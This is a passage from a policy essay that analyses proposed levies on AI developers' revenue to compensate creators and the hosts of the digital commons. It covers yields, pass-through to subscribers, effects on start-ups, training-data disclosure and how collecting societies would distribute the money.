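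The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the president's draft decision at the October 2026 summit in Armenia, kept the suggested rates and proposed a working group. It would also let the fund start spending before governments agree on a formula for sharing the money, but only once the fund has reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

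It may be too early to call the fund a failure, but a drafter should not expect much from a voluntary AI levy, even if the rate is low and governments endorse it. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* makes a similar point about a Dutch language model whose developers use only licensed material. Their contracts work somewhat like a levy but can't compel the large commercial developers, which have most of the revenue, to take part.

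### What $50 million would buy

A 1% levy on the revenue of Model A's developer yields $50 million a year. The table compares that with a levy on a whole industry, using an invented figure of $100 billion for the industry's revenue.

| Recipient | 1% of $5 billion | 1% of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million creators, equally | $5 each | $100 each |
| Hosts of the commons | $50 million in total | $1 billion in total |
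| Every US resident | 15 cents each | $3 each |

Only the hosts would get a useful amount from a single developer. That amount would cover 10,000 bills like the one a single crawler caused for Read the Docs, and it is roughly a quarter of the Wikimedia Foundation's annual spending. For creators, the money would be worth collecting only if the levy covered the whole industry, and even then a $100 payment would not replace a lost commission.

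Paying a dividend to every resident requires a far larger charge. If A's developer were worth $100 billion, Sanders's tax would take $50 billion in shares. A 5% annual return on those shares would be $2.5 billion, or about $7 per resident.

The rate should follow from the reason for the charge. If crawling costs hosts $30 million a year and the developers responsible earn $100 billion, a levy of 0.03% would cover the hosts' costs. If the aim is to share wealth, there is no such calculation, and legislators have to choose a rate as they do with other taxes. A charge on profits would raise nothing from a developer that reinvests everything it earns, while a charge on revenue would have to be paid even by a company that is losing money.

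### Who would really pay

Developers would probably pass much of a levy on to their customers. KIberblick expects higher prices if the German plan becomes law, and the German government warns that new rules could make foundation models more expensive or less available. A 1% levy, passed on in full, would add about 20 cents to a $20 monthly subscription. An American subscriber might pay $2.40 more a year and get back a dividend of 15 cents, or $3 if the levy covered the whole $100 billion industry. Users of free chatbots might instead be allowed fewer questions.

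If developers pass a levy on to users, that undermines the promise that only the companies will pay. The levy may still be reasonable, since people who use AI heavily also gain from the commons and can fairly be asked to help maintain it. A one-time tax on shares is harder to pass on because it doesn't raise the cost of answering a question, but investors who expect another will demand a higher return before they fund the next model.

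### Whether a levy protects incumbents

*ASCAP for AI*, a blog post, argues that compulsory payments for training data would keep out challengers. That is true of large fees due before training. If the licences for a competitive model cost $100 million, Google could afford them but a start-up could not. Under a 1% levy on revenue, however, a start-up would owe nothing until it had sales, and only $10,000 on sales of $1 million. If the levy also replaced the need for licences, it could even help new companies.

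Requiring developers to buy licences as well as pay the levy would again risk favouring large companies. Under Open Future's plan, those companies could still sign exclusive contracts for content behind paywalls. A minimum revenue threshold would spare small developers, provided the levy applied only to revenue above it. Sanders's bill instead takes half of the whole company, so a company that reaches the bill's threshold faces a sudden, large charge.

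### Payment as a reason to stay secret

A levy on revenue is easy to collect because it requires no information about training data. But it also gives developers an argument against disclosing what data they used, since everyone pays the same percentage regardless. Michael Copps objected to a spectrum fee on the grounds that broadcasters could buy their way out of a duty, and his objection applies here too.

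Collecting societies would still need some information about the training data to divide the money fairly. Without it, they would probably use sales or past royalties, which favour authors who are already successful. The University of Southampton's *Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief* therefore combines a compulsory licence with training-data disclosure and an audit body, and would make each a condition of entering the British AI market.

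A statute should state that payment does not release a developer from any other duty. It could also set a higher rate for developers that keep their training data secret. If the rate were 1% for developers with an audited training-data summary and 2% for everyone else, refusing the audit would cost A's developer $50 million a year. The law would have to require payment even from developers that claim to have used no public data, because otherwise a developer could avoid paying by refusing to disclose what it used.

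### Money for rightholders and nothing for the commons

Collecting societies pay their members, who are mostly professional authors, musicians and publishers. Wikipedia editors are unlikely to be members, and they have already given everyone permission to copy the articles. Germany's plan would send all the money through these societies. An essay in Bot Populi reports that an Indian government working paper from December 2025 proposes a similar scheme, in which a compulsory payment linked to revenue would go only to registered rightholders. The essay warns that such a levy would leave "the commons itself uncompensated".

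Licensing may disappoint professional creators too. Drexl (2025), of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, notes that it does not by itself guarantee them fair pay, because publishers and other companies often hold the rights. Those companies increasingly use AI themselves, at the creators' expense.

A legislature that relies on the argument from the commons should therefore fix the hosts' share in the statute, as Open Future suggests, instead of leaving it to a committee of rightholders. A 30% share would give hosts $15 million of the $50 million from A's developer. The statute also has to define a host. Stack Overflow and Reddit belong to companies, and paying those companies would do nothing for the volunteers who answered the questions. One solution is to limit the share to non-profit organisations whose collections anyone may copy, and to let the people who write and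 maintain those collections elect the board that divides the money.
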